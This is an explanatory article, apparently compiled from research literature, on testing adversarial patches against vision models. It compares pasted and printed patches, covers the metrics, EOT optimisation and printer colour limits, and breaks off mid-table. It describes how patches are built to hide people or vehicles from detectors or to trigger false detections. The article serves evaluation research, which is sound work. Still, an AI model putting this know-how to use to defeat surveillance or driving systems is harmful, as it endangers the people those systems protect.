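# Digitally pasted versus printed patches in testing adversarial attacks on vision systems

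## What pasted and printed patch tests measure

An adversarial patch is a bounded pattern that makes an image-recognition model err when it appears in the image. To a person it looks like a colourful sticker or a scrap of abstract art. A program creates the pattern by feeding the model many pictures that contain it, measuring how close the output comes to the intended mistake, and adjusting the pattern's pixels to bring it closer. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) gave the best-known example in *Adversarial Patch*. A standard model labelled their photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. After they laid a printed patch on the table, it labelled a new photograph "toaster" with 99% confidence. Most earlier attacks made small changes to the pixels of one particular picture. A patch replaces a small region outright, and the attacker need not know what the rest of the picture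 will contain.

Researchers can test a patch by pasting it into photographs with software, or by printing it and pointing a camera at it. Pasting takes much less effort, and *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) criticizes evaluations for often using only pasted patches. Yet the threat motivating most of this work is a printed object in front of a camera.

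### How a patch makes a model err

An image classifier assigns one label to a whole picture, even if the picture contains several objects. An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives each box a label and a score. A patch that works on a classifier may do little to a detector. Brown and colleagues believed that their patch fooled classifiers by being more salient to the network than any real object in the picture. They expected a detector to put a "toaster" box around the patch and treat the rest of the picture as before.

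An attacker who wants more than that has to optimise for a particular mistake, such as failing to detect an object. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) describes a printed sheet, designed by Thys and colleagues, that hides people from YOLO, a widely used family of detectors. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (Wu, Lim and colleagues, 2019) explains why hiding an object is difficult. A detector usually produces hundreds or thousands of candidate boxes that overlap the object, keeps the one with the highest score and discards its neighbours. If the patch suppresses only one candidate, another takes its place, so the patch has to lower all their scores at once.

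A patch can also leave the detector's box in place but change its label, so that a stop sign is labeled as something else, or it can create a box where there is no object. *APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019), a public collection of photographs of patches that cause this second kind of error, gives the example of a pattern on a road that a self-driving car's detector marks as another car. The vehicle then brakes or swerves for no reason that a bystander can see.

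### Kinds of test, in order of realism

A printed patch goes through several steps before it reaches the model. A printer reproduces the pixel values as closely as its inks and paper allow. The paper reflects the light around it and may bend. The patch looks smaller from a distance and narrower from one side. The camera's lens and sensor capture the image, and its software processes and compresses it. Tests differ in how many of these steps actually happen and how many are simulated in software.

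In a **pasted test**, software inserts the patch's pixels into an existing photograph. The patch is never printed or photographed, so any tilt, shadow or blur on it is simulated. Experimenters can test a patch on many images this way. Brown and colleagues, for example, pasted each patch, at each size, into 400 randomly chosen images.

For a **re-photographed composite**, the experimenter prints the whole pasted picture, photographs the print and gives that photograph to the model. The pattern passes through a real printer and camera, but it lies on the same flat sheet as the object it is meant to disturb, so the two share their light, focus and angle. *Brightness-Restricted Adversarial Attack Patch* (2023) criticizes earlier experiments of this type because they simplify the three-dimensional relation between patch and target, and because a printed picture cannot represent every target. The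 method descends from work by Kurakin and colleagues, who printed and photographed entire altered images, according to the survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022). Wu and colleagues used a similar method that they called "paper dolls". They printed patches and photographs separately, laid the patches on the photographs, and took pictures of the result. The patch then has a real edge and can crumple, but the person wearing it is still a flat picture.

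In a **printed test**, the experimenter prints only the patch and puts it in a real scene, which may be staged. Wu and colleagues had a person hold posters at 15 locations, and at each one they photographed every poster from two distances and at two heights. A staged scene can also be a miniature. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) stuck small decals on die-cast model vehicles, on the grounds that an object fills the same number of pixels if its size and its distance from the camera shrink by the same factor.

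The most realistic tests of printed patches leave the scene uncontrolled. For APRICOT, 20 volunteers photographed printed patches in public places they chose. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) comes close, with printed sheets on and around full-size cars, parked and moving, in sun and shade, seen from about 40 and 60 metres up.

| Test | What goes through the printer | What stands before the camera | What sets the patch's light, distance and angle |
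|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted test | Nothing | The scene without the patch | Software |
| Re-photographed composite | Patch and background as one picture | A flat print | Software within the picture, the experimenter for the print as a whole |
| Printed test, staged scene | The patch alone | A real object or model with the patch | The experimenter |
| Printed test, uncontrolled scene | The patch alone | An everyday scene with the patch | Mostly circumstance |

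*REAP* (2022), a benchmark that inserts patches digitally into real images, acknowledges that printing and photographing patches is the most realistic method but lists its drawbacks, including that research groups have used different printers. Simulated scenes are an alternative that allows exact control of the viewpoint, but they involve no physical printing.

Published labels follow this order only loosely. Some papers call the pasted test "semi-physical", a name that would suit a re-photographed composite at least as well. "Physical" covers an even wider range of tests. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) groups re-photographed composites and printed patches in real scenes together as physical-world evaluation. The physical test in *The Translucent Patch* (2020) uses a printed film on a camera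 lens, but the camera points at a computer screen playing the test videos. *From Pixels to Reality* (2026) uses "digital-physical" for a patch that a smartphone displays to a face-recognition camera. The physical test in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* also relies on a screen, so the paper drops the usual penalty on unprintable colours. Readers can classify most tests by checking what was printed and what was in front of the camera.

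### The measures

**Intersection over union** (IoU) measures how well two boxes match by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover together. If a true box is 100 by 100 pixels and a predicted box of the same size is shifted 50 pixels to the right, they share 5,000 pixels and together cover 15,000, so the IoU is 0.33. Under the common rule that a detection needs an IoU of at least 0.50, the detector has missed the object.

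**Detection confidence** is the score, from 0 to 1, that the detector gives a box. Users discard boxes that score below a threshold, so the choice of threshold can decide whether an attack counts as a success. In one example from Shrestha and colleagues, a pasted patch lowered a vehicle's score from 0.90 to 0.42. The vehicle goes undetected at their threshold of 0.50 but would still be detected at the 0.30 that Braunegg and colleagues used.

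**Objectness** is a score for whether a candidate box contains any object, whatever its class. Several YOLO versions multiply it by a class probability to get the confidence. If objectness is 0.8 and the probability of "person" is 0.9, the confidence is 0.72. A patch that cuts objectness to 0.2 lowers the confidence to 0.18 without changing the class probability. Hiding attacks therefore often try to lower objectness, and *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* bases its measure of printed patches on it. Measuring the change in objectness also captures attacks that weaken a detection without removing it.

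**Attack success rate** is the share of eligible trials in which the model fails as the attacker intended. Suppose a detector finds the car in 80 of 100 photographs without a patch, then misses 20 of those 80 cars when a patch is added. The success rate is 20/80, or 25%. Counting every missed car in all 100 photographs would give 40%, but half of those cars were missed even without the patch. Shrestha and colleagues count only objects the model detects without the patch, and if there are none, they call the rate undefined instead of zero.

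The definition of failure also varies. Brown and colleagues required the label "toaster". Wu and colleagues required that no box remain on the person, and recorded a box covering less than half of the person as a partial success. Braunegg and colleagues, whose patches create false detections, counted any sufficiently confident box that overlapped the patch with an IoU of at least 0.10 and was no more than twice the patch's size. Success rates from these three papers therefore cannot be compared directly.

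**Average precision** (AP) avoids a fixed confidence threshold. The evaluator ranks all the detector's boxes for a class by confidence and, at each correct box, calculates the fraction of boxes so far that are correct. AP is the sum of these fractions divided by the number of real objects in the class. Suppose there are four people, and the ranked boxes are correct, correct, wrong and correct, so one person is never found. The fractions are 1, 1 and 3/4, and AP is 2.75 divided by 4, or 0.69. If a patch removes the top box, the remaining boxes are correct, wrong and correct, and AP drops to 0.42. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over classes.

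An attack can look stronger or weaker on the same photographs depending on whether it is scored by AP or success rate. When Wu and colleagues printed their patterns on shirts, the attack looked most damaging when measured by AP, because the detectors that still found the wearer tended to draw several boxes around parts of the person. These extra boxes lower AP but don't help an attacker who needs to go undetected.

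### Optimising for many views at once

A pattern tuned to one exact picture tends to stop working when the camera moves. The standard remedy is Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced: optimise the pattern for its average effect over many random changes. Brown and colleagues' version for patches is

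$$p^{*} = \arg\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,t,\,l}\left[\log P\left(y_{\text{target}} \mid A(x, p, t, l)\right)\right]$$

Here $p$ is the patch, $x$ a photograph from a training set, $t$ a transformation such as a rotation or a change of scale, $l$ a location in the photograph, and $y_{\text{target}}$ the label that the attacker wants. The operator $A$ applies $t$ to the patch and pastes it into $x$ at $l$. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random draws of $x$, $t$ and $l$, and $p^{*}$ is the patch that makes this average largest. At each step the program pastes the patch into randomly drawn photographs, with random transformations and locations, then adjusts the patch's pixel values in the direction that raises the average. Because of the logarithm, failing badly in some views lowers a patch's average sharply. A patch that gives the target label a probability of 0.99 upright and 0.01 tilted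 averages −2.31 over the two views, whereas one that gives it 0.60 in both scores higher, at −0.51. To hide an object, the attacker minimises the average detection score instead.

How well simulated transformations prepare a patch for the real world depends on which ones are chosen. For flat images, Athalye and colleagues chose rescaling, rotation, shifts of position, lightening or darkening, and random noise. They noted that nobody can capture the true distribution of physical conditions without modelling all the physics perfectly, so the optimisation uses an approximation. A pasted test usually uses the same approximation. Brown and colleagues, for example, rescaled their patches and inserted them at random places in both training and scoring. A high score in such a test shows that the optimisation worked for the simulated changes, but it does not show whether those changes resemble the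 ones that occur when a printed patch is photographed.

### Editing an image and altering a scene

*Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes digital from physical attacks by when the attacker acts. A digital attack changes pixels after the camera has formed the image, while a physical attack changes the object or interferes with the lens before then. Pasting a patch into an image is a digital attack by this definition. Taken literally, the test result therefore describes an attacker who can alter the image between the camera and the model, and who would have little reason to change only a patch. Papers that report pasted tests usually make claims about someone who can put a sticker on a sign but has no access to the system.

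*Minority Reports Defense* (2020) motivates patch attacks with the example of small stickers on road signs, but it defines the attacker as someone who can choose a square anywhere in the digital image and set every pixel inside it to any value. This is a prudent assumption for work on a defence, because it gives the attacker more control than any printer could. An attack evaluated on the same assumption, however, benefits from abilities that its user will not have. The results in Brown and colleagues' paper need the same caution, because its curves of success against patch size all come from pasted patches. Its printed evidence consists of demonstrations and a trial on a third-party phone app, where the patch had some effect only when it filled a large part of the picture.

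Pasted and printed patches can have very different success rates. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) attached printed patches to seven objects, including road signs, a laptop and a book, and photographed them from many positions. For each photograph, they also used software to warp the same patch to fit the camera position and overlay it on a computer reconstruction of the scene. In the most extreme group of views, from less than a metre away and more than 45 degrees to the side, the overlaid patch succeeded in 59.85% of views and the printed one in 0.19%. In views from nearly straight ahead, the printed patch did better than the overlay. Across all views, the two rates were within seven percentage points of each other because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled.

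## How a patch is pasted into a photograph, and what pasting leaves out

In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019), Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé described how they made and tested their person-hiding patch. Most later work uses a similar procedure, according to *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*. A pasted test of this kind has six steps:

1. Choose a photograph that contains the target.
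2. Find the target from a box around it, which comes from a human label or from a detector.
3. Scale the patch to suit the box, then rotate or warp it.
4. Blend the patch into the photograph through a mask.
5. Resize the result to the size that the model accepts.
6. Run the model and compare its output with the output for the unpatched photograph.

The third and fourth steps amount to one formula:

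$$x' = (1-a)\,x + a\cdot C(T(P))$$

Here $P$ is the patch, $T$ the warp that moves it into place, $x$ the photograph and $x'$ the composite. $C$ stands for any simulated printing and lighting. The mask $a$ is 1 at pixels where the patch covers the photograph, 0 elsewhere, and between 0 and 1 along a softened edge. If an edge pixel has a mask value of 0.5, a photograph value of 0.2 and a patch value of 0.8, its value in the composite is 0.5. The formula simplifies one from Shrestha and colleagues, whose $C$ rounds the patch's colours to a set of inks and randomly varies the paper's reflectance, its gloss and the light on it at each optimisation step.

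Some studies leave $C$ out. The operator that Brown and colleagues used, for example, only transforms the patch and inserts it. Leaving $C$ out means assuming that the printer reproduces every value in the file exactly, that a value of 0.8 in the file will be 0.8 in the photograph under any light, and that the camera does nothing to the patch. The photograph $x$ has already been through a lens, a sensor and the camera's software, but the patch has not, so $C$ has to include their effects on the patch too.

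### Choosing the photograph and placing the patch

Thys and colleagues used INRIA, a collection of photographs that mostly show pedestrians at full length. They avoided larger collections such as COCO, where the label "person" can apply to a single visible hand, because such pictures have no consistent place for a patch. Pasted tests may therefore use photographs that suit pasting.

Their boxes came from running the target detector on the unpatched photographs. This saves labelling, and an attacker could use footage from the place they want to enter. It also means the detector finds 100% of the people in the unpatched photographs by definition, since anyone it missed is not in the test. The detector found 87% with a patch of random noise on each person, and 26% with the best optimised patch.

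The software put every patch at the same position relative to the box. In most of the failures among the published examples, the patch was off the person's centre, and when the team filmed a printed copy, holding it in the right position seemed to matter a good deal. A pasted test that uses the label to centre the patch leaves out the placement errors a person would make when holding a sheet of cardboard.

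When the patch is scaled to the box, the size it would have in real life changes with the person's posture. Suppose the software makes the patch a fifth as tall as the box. On a person standing 1.8 metres tall, the patch is 36 cm high. If the same person crouches to 0.9 metres, it shrinks to 18 cm. A printed sheet would stay the same size and cover more of the body.

A pasted patch can also cause a failure without any adversarial pattern, just by covering the centre of the target. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that a plain grey patch can make a model fail to locate a person. Models that draw the tightest boxes are affected most, because a tight box loses its overlap with the true one more easily when the middle of the target is hidden. Printed patches also cover part of the target, but not always its exact centre.

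The size of a pasted patch and the surface it covers can also be physically impossible. Shrestha and colleagues give the example of a composite that stretches over a truck's cab, the gap behind it and the cargo bed, where no single flat decal could lie. They require the decal to fit on one flat panel without overhang. The shape can also change between the file and the print. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, the patch for a car's roof is 200 by 160 pixels when pasted and about 1,189 by 841 mm when printed. The ratio of length to width is 1.25 in the file and 1.41 in the print, so the print cannot be an exact enlargement.

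Some pasted tests also optimise the patch for the same photograph used to score it, whereas a printed patch has to work in photographs not yet taken. Shrestha and colleagues measured the effect of this difference on 24 simulated aerial images, using a model that marks which pixels belong to a vehicle. A single patch for all vehicles, with no limits on its colours or detail, succeeded on 58% of the images, while patches made separately for each image succeeded on all of them. The separate patches also made the model miss 47% of the vehicle's uncovered pixels, compared with 6.5% for the shared patch. The paper treats the separate patches as an upper bound, not as a feasible attack.

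### Colour, light and edges

An image file can contain colours that a printer's inks cannot produce, so the printer substitutes others, often much duller. Some pasted patches also contain pixel values that don't correspond to any colour. Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, point out that an earlier attack, DPatch, never restricted its pixel values to the range from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). A neural network will accept a value of 3 as input, even though no screen or printer can reproduce it.

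Lee and Kolter ran DPatch with and without the restriction. The detector's mean average precision was 55.4% without a patch, 9.2% with the unrestricted patch and 39.6% with the restricted one. Under their own attack, precision rose from 0.25% without the restriction to 13.8% with it. The unrestricted patches always occupied the top left corner at a fixed size, while the restricted ones varied in position, size, angle and brightness, so these differences are not due to the restriction alone.

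Pasting can also leave out the effect of a scene's light on the patch's brightness. On a shaded street, a sheet of white paper might have a pixel value of 0.4, while white areas in a patch pasted without $C$ would have a value of 1.0, two and a half times as high. In full sun the error may be small. The *REAP* benchmark found that attack success was 14 and 23 percentage points higher on two detectors when the patch was not adjusted to the light in each picture.

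The formula also puts the patch in front of everything else. Wherever the mask is 1, the patch replaces the photograph, even where an arm, a bag strap or a lamp post would have hidden part of a real patch. The pasted patch stays flat even where the shirt beneath it is creased, and it casts no shadow.

The border of a pasted patch is often sharper than anything else in the picture. Wu and colleagues listed three possible reasons why their patches did better pasted than printed: artefacts along this border, the effects of pixelation and compression, and differences in appearance and texture between the digital patch and the large print. A softer mask reduces the border problem but does not make the edge look as it would through a particular lens.

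### Inserting pixels after the camera has finished

A camera's sensor turns light into an electrical signal with two kinds of noise: shot noise, which depends on the strength of the light, and read noise, which does not. As *ISPCloak* (2026) explains, the camera's image signal processor then turns this signal into an ordinary colour picture through a series of corrections, many of them non-linear. The camera usually compresses the picture before saving it. A digital patch is pasted in after all these steps, so it gets neither the sensor noise nor the corrections. If the software passes the composite directly to the model, the patch is also never compressed, although the scene around it usually has been.

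*Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021) notes that earlier attacks assumed the camera would preserve the adversarial pattern. The paper shows that this assumption can fail by designing attacks for one camera's processor or lens. These attacks produced the intended label more than 90% of the time with that camera but did not affect other cameras, even when they fed the same classifier. A pasted test cannot reveal this dependence on the camera because the patch never passes through one.

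Wu and colleagues used their paper dolls, printed photographs on which they laid printed patches, to find out which omission mattered most. The dolls removed the complications of a large poster and a real person, yet the patches worked only slightly better than on posters and still worse than when pasted digitally. The team concluded that the imaging process, including pixelation, compression and the camera's processing, was the main cause of the loss. The experiment only partly supports this, because it used 20 photographs and the patches were printed as well as photographed. The team could rule out colour errors only by judging that the prints were faithful.

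### Checking whether the camera could see the detail

The patch file has its own grid of pixels, called **texels** to distinguish them from the pixels of the photograph. A photograph taken from far away has too few pixels to show every texel. Shrestha and colleagues calculate how many texels fit across one image pixel:

$$\rho = \frac{R\,g}{s}$$

$R$ is the number of texels across the patch, $s$ is the patch's width in metres, and $g$ is the width of the scene that one image pixel covers, also in metres. In their main example, a patch of 256 texels is 2.0 metres wide and each image pixel covers 0.056 metres:

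$$\rho = \frac{256 \times 0.056}{2.0} \approx 7.2$$

The patch is about 36 pixels wide in the photograph, and each pixel averages the light from a block of roughly 7 by 7 texels. The patch file holds 196,608 colour values (256 × 256 texels with three values each), but the photograph has fewer than 4,000 values for the patch.

The limit in the paper is about two texels per pixel. At that scale, if a patch has alternating black and white stripes one texel wide, every image pixel covers the equivalent of one black and one white stripe, however the two grids line up. All the pixels come out the same grey, and the stripes are lost. At 7.2 texels per pixel, much coarser patterns are lost too. A camera needs at least two pixels for each pair of black and white stripes, so the narrowest stripes it could record here are about seven texels, or 5.6 cm, wide.

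The ratio of texels to pixels grows with distance. For a camera pointing straight down, $g$ is proportional to height, and with this study's camera it is 0.056 metres at a height of about 40 metres. The same patch has 3.6 texels per pixel from 20 metres and 10.8 from 60 metres.

Readers can do the check without knowing any distances, because $s/g$ is the patch's width in image pixels. A patch that is 250 texels high and appears 50 pixels high has five texels per pixel. The relevant pixels are those in the image the model receives, so if software first shrinks a photograph from 1,280 pixels wide to 640, the number of texels per pixel doubles.

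A composite can keep detail that a camera would lose, depending on how the software shrinks the patch. A common method, linear interpolation, calculates each new pixel from the four nearest texels. At 7.2 texels per pixel, this ignores more than 40 of the roughly 51 texels that the pixel should represent. For example, a white patch might have one black texel in the middle of every 7 by 7 block. A camera that sees one block per pixel would record a nearly white patch, since 48 of every 49 texels are white. Software that samples only the middle texel of each block would make the patch solid black.

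When the software samples only a few of a patch's texels, the optimisation can exploit this by adjusting those few. Wu and colleagues noticed a related effect, that some texels hardly ever affected the picture when their program shrank patches by linear interpolation. They added a small penalty on total variation, a measure of how much neighbouring texels differ, so that the optimisation would adjust every texel.

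Software can avoid the problem by averaging the whole block of texels. Shrestha and colleagues blur the patch before pasting it, by an amount that depends on $\rho$. Resizing then weakens the attack much as distance would. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* describes how neighbouring colours mix and fine patterns fade, and counters this loss by building patches from larger areas of uniform colour.

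A pasted patch with one texel per pixel can still be too sharp. It can have a pure black pixel next to a pure white one, whereas a lens would spread some light from the white pixel into the black one.

### Which shortcuts favour the attack

| Shortcut in the pasted test | Effect on the pasted score | Do common random transformations address it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel values outside the valid range | Favours the attack | No, but clipping the values does |
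| Colours that no printer can make | Either way | No, unless $C$ or a penalty limits the colours |
| Brightness unrelated to the scene | Either way | Partly, through random brightness and contrast |
| Patch always in front, whole and flat | Favours the attack | Rarely, through simulated creases or missing pieces |
| Sharp border | Either way, though probably in the attack's favour | No |
| Pixels inserted after the camera's processing | Usually favours the attack | Partly, through random noise |
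| Placement centred by the label | Favours the attack | Partly, through random shifts |
| Impossible size or surface | Favours the attack | No |
| Detail too fine for the camera | Favours the attack | Partly, through random scaling |

Several of these shortcuts favour the attack by giving it options that a printed patch lacks, such as impossible pixel values, finer detail or a larger surface. These options cannot make the best possible patch worse, because the attacker can ignore them. Perfect placement and an unobstructed view also help the attack, because they remove conditions in which the patch would often fail.

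Shrestha and colleagues show how much such freedoms can help an attack. On one model, a pasted patch 1.2 metres wide succeeded on 4.2% of vehicles when its pixels were unrestricted, but on only 0.1% under the full set of restrictions, which reduced the number of values the optimisation controlled from 196,608 to 378. Physical limits don't explain the whole drop, because the restrictions also required the patch to resemble an ordinary cargo marking.

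Unprintable colours also give the optimiser extra options, but they do not always make a patch more effective, because optimisation rarely finds the best possible patch. When Shrestha and colleagues replaced an evenly spaced palette with colours they had measured from a printer, pasted patches became more effective against three of six models that label pixels with a fixed set of classes. They became less effective against two of four detectors and against a model that takes its classes from a text prompt. Each palette had a limited number of inks, so the evenly spaced palette was not simply the printable one with extra colours added.

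*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* reports a similar result. In a test with pasted patches, the person-hiding patch by Thys and colleagues, made with a penalty on unprintable colours, lowered average precision to 25%. A patch made by the same approach without the penalty lowered it only to 45%. The test compared a single pair of patches, so chance in the optimisation could account for some of the difference.

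Light can also raise or lower the score. A pasted patch that is too bright for a shaded street may dominate the picture, but a printed patch in direct sun may have more contrast than its pasted version. The camera's processing usually blurs or distorts the pattern, but *ISPCloak* cites work in which certain processors amplified adversarial patterns.

Errors in geometry can also make a pasted patch seem more or less effective than a printed one. In Yuan and Zhang's comparison, pasted patches overstated the attack's success in close side views and understated it from nearly straight ahead. They attribute the overstatement to the pasted pattern still looking as if it faced the camera.

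### What random transformations can and cannot fix

Thys and colleagues rotated each patch by up to 20 degrees either way, changed its size, brightness and contrast, and added noise, both when optimising the patch and when testing it. These changes address part of what pasting leaves out, and the brightness and contrast changes are in effect a crude version of $C$.

But the software makes these changes at random, without matching them to the photograph, so it is as likely to brighten a patch in a dark alley as to darken it. The resulting score is an average over invented conditions. It can be too high, or too low if those conditions are harsher than the real ones.

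Researchers have added more elaborate transformations. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* lists simulated creases, patches with pieces cut out, changes in perspective and bending cloth. *ISPCloak* mentions that ProjAttacker and Camera-Agnostic Patch simulate the camera's image processing during optimisation. These additions can make training more like the conditions a printed patch will face, but none of them corrects a patch that is too large for its surface.

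Training with more transformations does not always produce a better patch. Wu and colleagues trained one patch with simulated fabric crumpling, expecting it to do better on clothes, but it did worse than their standard patch when pasted digitally, printed on posters or worn on shirts. They believe the extra distortion made the optimisation too difficult. Simpler changes to brightness, contrast, angle and position did help. On printed posters, the patch trained with them lowered average precision more than one trained with resizing alone, although the advantage was smaller when the team counted how often the person went undetected.

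## What printing does to a patch

A screen makes colours by emitting red, green and blue light in amounts set by the three values of each pixel in the image file. A printer covers white paper with inks that absorb light. Cyan ink absorbs red light, magenta absorbs green and yellow absorbs blue, and most printers add black. The printer makes green by combining cyan and yellow, but real inks also absorb some of the light they should let through, so the printed green is darker and duller than the one on the screen. Light, saturated colours are often impossible to print this way, as Yale Paprika's *RGB vs. CMYK* explains.

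A **printer's gamut** is the set of colours it can reproduce with a particular ink and paper. An optimiser without colour limits usually produces a patch with some colours outside that set, which the printer has to replace.

### How the printer replaces colours

Colour-management software replaces the colours a printer can't produce, using a profile of the printer's gamut. It can move each unprintable colour to the edge of the gamut and leave the others unchanged, or shrink the whole range of colours until they all fit.

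Suppose a patch has stripes of the same hue, with a vividness of 80 and 100, and the printer can reach only 60. If the software reduces both to 60, the stripes disappear. If it scales every colour to three-fifths of its vividness, the stripes print at 48 and 60. The pattern survives with less contrast, but a colour at 50, which the printer could have reproduced exactly, falls to 30. A setting called the rendering intent determines which method the software uses, so the same file can produce two different patches on the same printer.

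Tan, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *DOEPatch* that neighbouring pixels differed slightly less in their printed patches than in the digital files. They attribute this loss of contrast to colours the printer could not reproduce, but blur from the camera would have the same effect.

### Paper, ink and print resolution

The gamut depends on the paper as well as the printer. No part of a print can be lighter than the bare paper, and colours usually look duller on matte paper than on glossy. According to Yale Paprika, anyone who saves a picture in printing colours is also choosing a paper and ink, often without knowing it. The usual default assumes a commercial press and coated paper. An inkjet printer then converts the file again for its own inks, but this does not restore vivid colours lost in the first conversion, even if the inkjet could have printed them.

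Print resolution matters less for most patches. A printer makes intermediate tones by scattering small dots of a few inks, so each texel (a pixel of the patch file) needs many dots. Tan and colleagues enlarged a patch of 300 by 300 texels to 30 by 30 cm, making each texel 1 mm wide. At 300 dots per inch, a texel that size has room for about 12 by 12 dots. A camera several metres away normally captures much less detail than the printer can reproduce.

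Miniatures are an exception. At a scale of 1:24, a patch 2 metres wide with 256 texels across becomes 83 mm wide, and each texel is only about a third of a millimetre across. A printer at 300 dots per inch fits about 4 by 4 dots in each texel, so it can print only 17 different amounts of each ink there. An experimenter working at this scale needs a printer with a higher resolution or a patch with fewer texels.

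### The non-printability score

The usual remedy for unprintable colours is a penalty during optimisation. Shrestha and colleagues trace it to an attack on face recognition by Sharif and colleagues. In its most common form, the **non-printability score** adds up each pixel's distance from the nearest colour on a list of printable ones:

$$\mathrm{NPS}(P) = \sum_{u} \min_{k \in K} \lVert P_u - k \rVert$$

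Here $P_u$ is the colour of pixel $u$ in the patch $P$, and $K$ is the list. A pixel whose colour is on the list adds nothing to the score. A pure green pixel with red, green and blue values of (0, 1, 0) adds 0.47 if the nearest listed colour is (0.1, 0.65, 0.3). The program multiplies the score by a weight, 0.01 in Tan and colleagues' work, and minimises the result together with the attack's loss.

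Published versions of the formula differ enough that their scores are not comparable. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* squares the distances. *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) averages over the pixels instead of summing, and its formula omits the search for the nearest colour. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, in the supplement to *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, count each distinct colour once and multiply its distances from all the listed colours. Multiplying can give an unprintable colour a score near zero. If a colour is 0.5 away from each of 30 listed colours, the product is about one billionth, even though the nearest listed colour is still 0.5 away.

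A bigger weakness is that the list of colours may not match the printer used in the experiment. Thys and colleagues describe the score as a measure of how well "a common printer" can represent the colours, and the survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) refers to "the typical printer". A patch can score well against such a list and still contain colours that the experiment's printer cannot make. Shrestha and colleagues criticise the use of generic lists, and they know of no earlier study that measured its own printer's gamut and restricted the optimisation to it.

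Tan and colleagues followed the procedure of Sharif and colleagues. They printed a palette covering a fifth of the RGB colour space on their own printer, photographed it with a phone and reduced the result to 30 colours for the list. The formula therefore works with either a measured list or a generic one, so it helps to check which kind a study used.

Even a measured list leaves two problems. The score is only a penalty, so the optimiser will keep an unprintable colour if its benefit to the attack outweighs the penalty. The list also contains printed colours rather than the file values that produce them. Suppose a file value of (0, 0.8, 0.2) prints as (0.2, 0.6, 0.3). The printed colour goes on the list, and the optimiser uses it in the patch. If the experimenter prints the patch file directly, the printer receives (0.2, 0.6, 0.3) and may produce something duller still. To get the intended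 colour, the experimenter has to reverse the mapping and send (0, 0.8, 0.2).

### Measuring a real printer

Shrestha and colleagues printed a chart of 216 colours on the printer and material they meant to use. They scanned it, straightened the scan using square markers in the corners, and compared each printed colour with the one they had requested.

Their measurements use CIELAB, a system that describes a colour by its lightness $L^*$, its position $a^*$ between green and red, and its position $b^*$ between blue and yellow. **Chroma** measures how far a colour is from grey:

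$$C^* = \sqrt{(a^*)^2 + (b^*)^2}$$

The mean chroma of the chart fell from 60.1 in the file to 32.7 in print, a loss of 46%.

For the overall difference between two colours, they used **CIEDE2000**, a scale that combines differences in lightness, chroma and hue and weights them to match human vision. One unit is roughly the smallest difference that a person can see in good conditions. People notice a change in chroma less when the colours are vivid, so the scale reduces it. For two vivid colours with the same lightness and hue, the difference is approximately

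$$\Delta E_{00} \approx \frac{\Delta C^*}{1 + 0.045\,\bar{C}^*}$$

where $\Delta C^*$ is the difference in chroma and $\bar{C}^*$ is the mean of the two chromas. A fall from 60.1 to 32.7 is 27.4 units of chroma but only about 8.9 units on this scale.

The median difference between requested and printed colours was 14.4 CIEDE2000 units, and one colour in twenty was off by more than 24.9. For comparison, colour software from X-Rite, which makes colour-measuring instruments, greys out any colour more than 4 units outside the chosen printer's range. X-Rite's figure measures something slightly different, since a printer can also miss a colour inside its range, but an error of 14.4 is plainly visible.

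The chart probably overstates the error for a patch in muted colours. A grid with six levels each of red, green and blue has 216 colours, and 152 of them have at least one of the three at its minimum or maximum, where printing is hardest. The scanner also adds its own errors, and the result applies only to one printer and one material. The scale measures colour differences as people see them, but a neural network may react strongly to a difference that people barely notice, or not at all to one they see easily.

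Comparing hues before and after printing can miss a loss of chroma, because a bright red and a dull red can have the same hue. Tan and colleagues compared the distribution of hues in their patches before and after printing them on a cotton T-shirt. They found similarities of 0.82 to 0.83, where 1 is a perfect match, and concluded that the non-printability score had greatly reduced the colour loss. However, a print could do well on this measure after losing half its chroma. They also gave no comparison with a patch made without the score.

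### Two patches that differ only in their colours

A patch restricted to the printer's limited range might attack less well. *Dynamic Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023) attributes the failure of its printed patches to this restriction. In the frames it presents, the detector's confidence in the false label "stop sign" stays below 0.5, but light, distance or the printing itself could also have caused the failure. Isolating the effect of the restriction requires comparing two patches that differ only in whether they are restricted to the printer's range.

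Shrestha and colleagues made two kinds of patch, one that could use an evenly spaced set of screen colours and one that could use only colours measured from the printed chart. Both were 2.0 metres wide and had the same 17 recorded settings, including the models used for optimisation, the training images and the number of steps. The team optimised each kind three times from different random starting points and tested the results on 2,534 simulated aerial views of three vehicles that were not used in the optimisation.

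The table gives **net attack success**, the attack success rate minus the rate for an unoptimised pattern of the same size in the same place. This size-matched control was an ordinary cargo marking. Each figure is the mean of three runs, in percentage points.

| Model | Evenly spaced colours | Measured colours | Do the ranges of the three runs separate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Labels pixels, fixed classes* | | | |
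| DeepLabv3-R101 | 48.2 | 60.2 | Yes |
| FCN-R50 | 17.5 | 20.1 | No |
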